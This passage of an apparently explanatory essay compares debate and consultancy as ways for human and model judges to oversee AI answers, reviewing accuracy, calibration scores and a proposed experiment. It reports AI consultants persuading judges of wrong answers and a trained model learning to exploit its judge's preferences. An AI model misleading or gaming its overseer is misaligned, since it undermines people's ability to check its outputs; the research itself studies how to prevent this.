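Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Consultancy made the mainstream group worse, mainly because consultants arguing for the wrong side talked many of its judges out of correct verdicts. Of the mainstream judges who started out right and faced such a consultant, only 39.5 percent were still right at the end. For sceptics, the final difference between debate and consultancy was only 4.7 points. Rahman and colleagues give it a p-value of 0.2 in their text but below 0.01 in a figure caption. With about 220 sessions of each kind, 0.2 is much more plausible, so the difference may be due to chance.

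The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges, so the results for people may be specific to COVID-19.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on subjects that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. The judges chose between a true statement and a false one before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, it barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

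The gain from debate looks large partly because these judges started below the 50 percent that guessing would give. People who knew nothing and guessed again would also rise to 50 percent on average. The percentages imply a group of 92 judges, and with that many, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing.

The same debates had mixed effects on language models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues think the stronger models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so the debaters had little to add. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This fits both the early experiments with hidden texts and Elasky and colleagues' finding about critics.

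### What confidence adds to a verdict

A verdict alone doesn't show how confident the judge was. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability for each answer and scored them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer. A judge who always reports 50 percent scores −1 on each question. Putting 99 percent on the right answer scores about −0.01, while putting 99 percent on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Each extra round also lowered the judge's score by 0.05.

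Judges of human consultancies were right 74 percent of the time but scored −1.24 on average, worse than if they had reported 50 percent at the start and stopped. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the −1.24. If they had reported 74 percent for their preferred answer every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before that penalty. Their confident mistakes cancelled almost all the gain from their correct answers. Judges of human debates did better, averaging −0.89.

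A well-calibrated judge is right about 80 percent of the time when they are 80 percent confident. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points for debates and 17 for consultancies. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right only 88 percent of the time. An overseer who accepted only near-certain verdicts would therefore accept more errors than the judges' stated confidence implies.

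Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reports 50 percent scores 0.25. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. On this measure, debate judges' confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant 50 percent, and consultancy judges' confidence was misleading.

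The Brier score treats a confidence of 20 as a 20 percent chance of being right. A judge who believes that about a true-or-false verdict should switch to the opposite one. Yet Rahman and colleagues had enough judges with initial confidence of 40 or less to analyse them as a group. These judges may have meant that they were mostly guessing, which would be a probability near 50 percent. Carro and colleagues' scale had the same ambiguity, since its zero meant "not at all confident". Such numbers may rank a judge's verdicts from least to most certain without being probabilities.

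For some purposes, ranking verdicts by confidence is enough. Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts people gave after reading a debate and discarded the less confident ones. Accuracy rose from 61.3 percent for all verdicts to 74.0 percent for those with a confidence of at least 75. With a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0 percent, but only 27.6 percent of the verdicts were left. This filter works if more confident verdicts tend to be right more often, even if a confidence of 85 doesn't mean an 85 percent chance of being right. An overseer could use it to decide which answers need a second look.

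The result of adding up judges' confidence depends on the size of the numbers as well as their order. When Carro and colleagues grouped people after the debate and took a majority vote in each group, 62.5 percent of the groups were right. Weighting each vote by confidence raised this to 65.3 percent. The percentages imply 72 groups, so weighting produced only two more correct decisions.

Judges who are less confident before a debate might also benefit more from it, though the evidence is weak. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 61.5 percent of those with low confidence but only 33.3 percent of those with high confidence. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people with low initial confidence gained about 4 points more than the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

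The advisers' confidence may be less useful than the judge's. Jiang and colleagues had advisers rate their confidence as high, medium or low, and converted the ratings to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The average squared error was about 0.10 when an adviser ended a turn with the right answer and 0.50 when it ended with the wrong one. The researchers conclude that advisers are well calibrated when they move towards the truth. But if advisers never chose "low", both figures imply that, whether right or wrong, they chose "high" about four times out of five, so a judge could learn almost nothing from the ratings.

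### Testing both formats on the same debates

None of these experiments has judges assess the same debates in both formats. Michael and colleagues' 84 percent and Rahman and colleagues' 70 percent come from studies that also differ in their questions, debaters and judges.

The closest test, in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, didn't involve debate. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and trained the model on which one the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. One likely reason is that two solutions are often both right or both wrong, so the judge can't choose between them on correctness. If each solution independently has a 70 percent chance of being right, this happens 58 percent of the time.

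A direct test would use pairs of answers in which one, both or neither is right. Two debaters would each defend one answer and criticise the other, and the judges wouldn't know how many of the answers were right. The researchers would randomly assign the judges to two groups and show each transcript to both. One group would say which answer is better, and the other would say whether each answer is correct. All the judges would also report the probability that their judgement is right. No judge should do both tasks, because someone who has just chosen answer A may be reluctant to call it incorrect.

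When exactly one answer is right, the researchers could compare the formats directly by treating a judge who accepts only one answer as having chosen it, and giving half credit when a judge accepts or rejects both. If judges chose correctly 70 percent of the time in one format and 80 percent in the other, the researchers would need about 290 independent judgements in each format for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

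When both answers are wrong, the first group can't give a right answer, but the second group's verdicts would show how often judges reject both. A third group could choose between A, B and "neither". If this group also rejected both answers in most of these pairs, the problem with forced choice would be having to pick an answer rather than seeing two answers together.

Researchers could run part of this test on Carro and colleagues' 200 existing debates. New judges could read each debate and say whether one of its two statements is true, without knowing that exactly one of them is. But because every debate includes a true statement, researchers would need new debates to find out what judges do when both sides are wrong.
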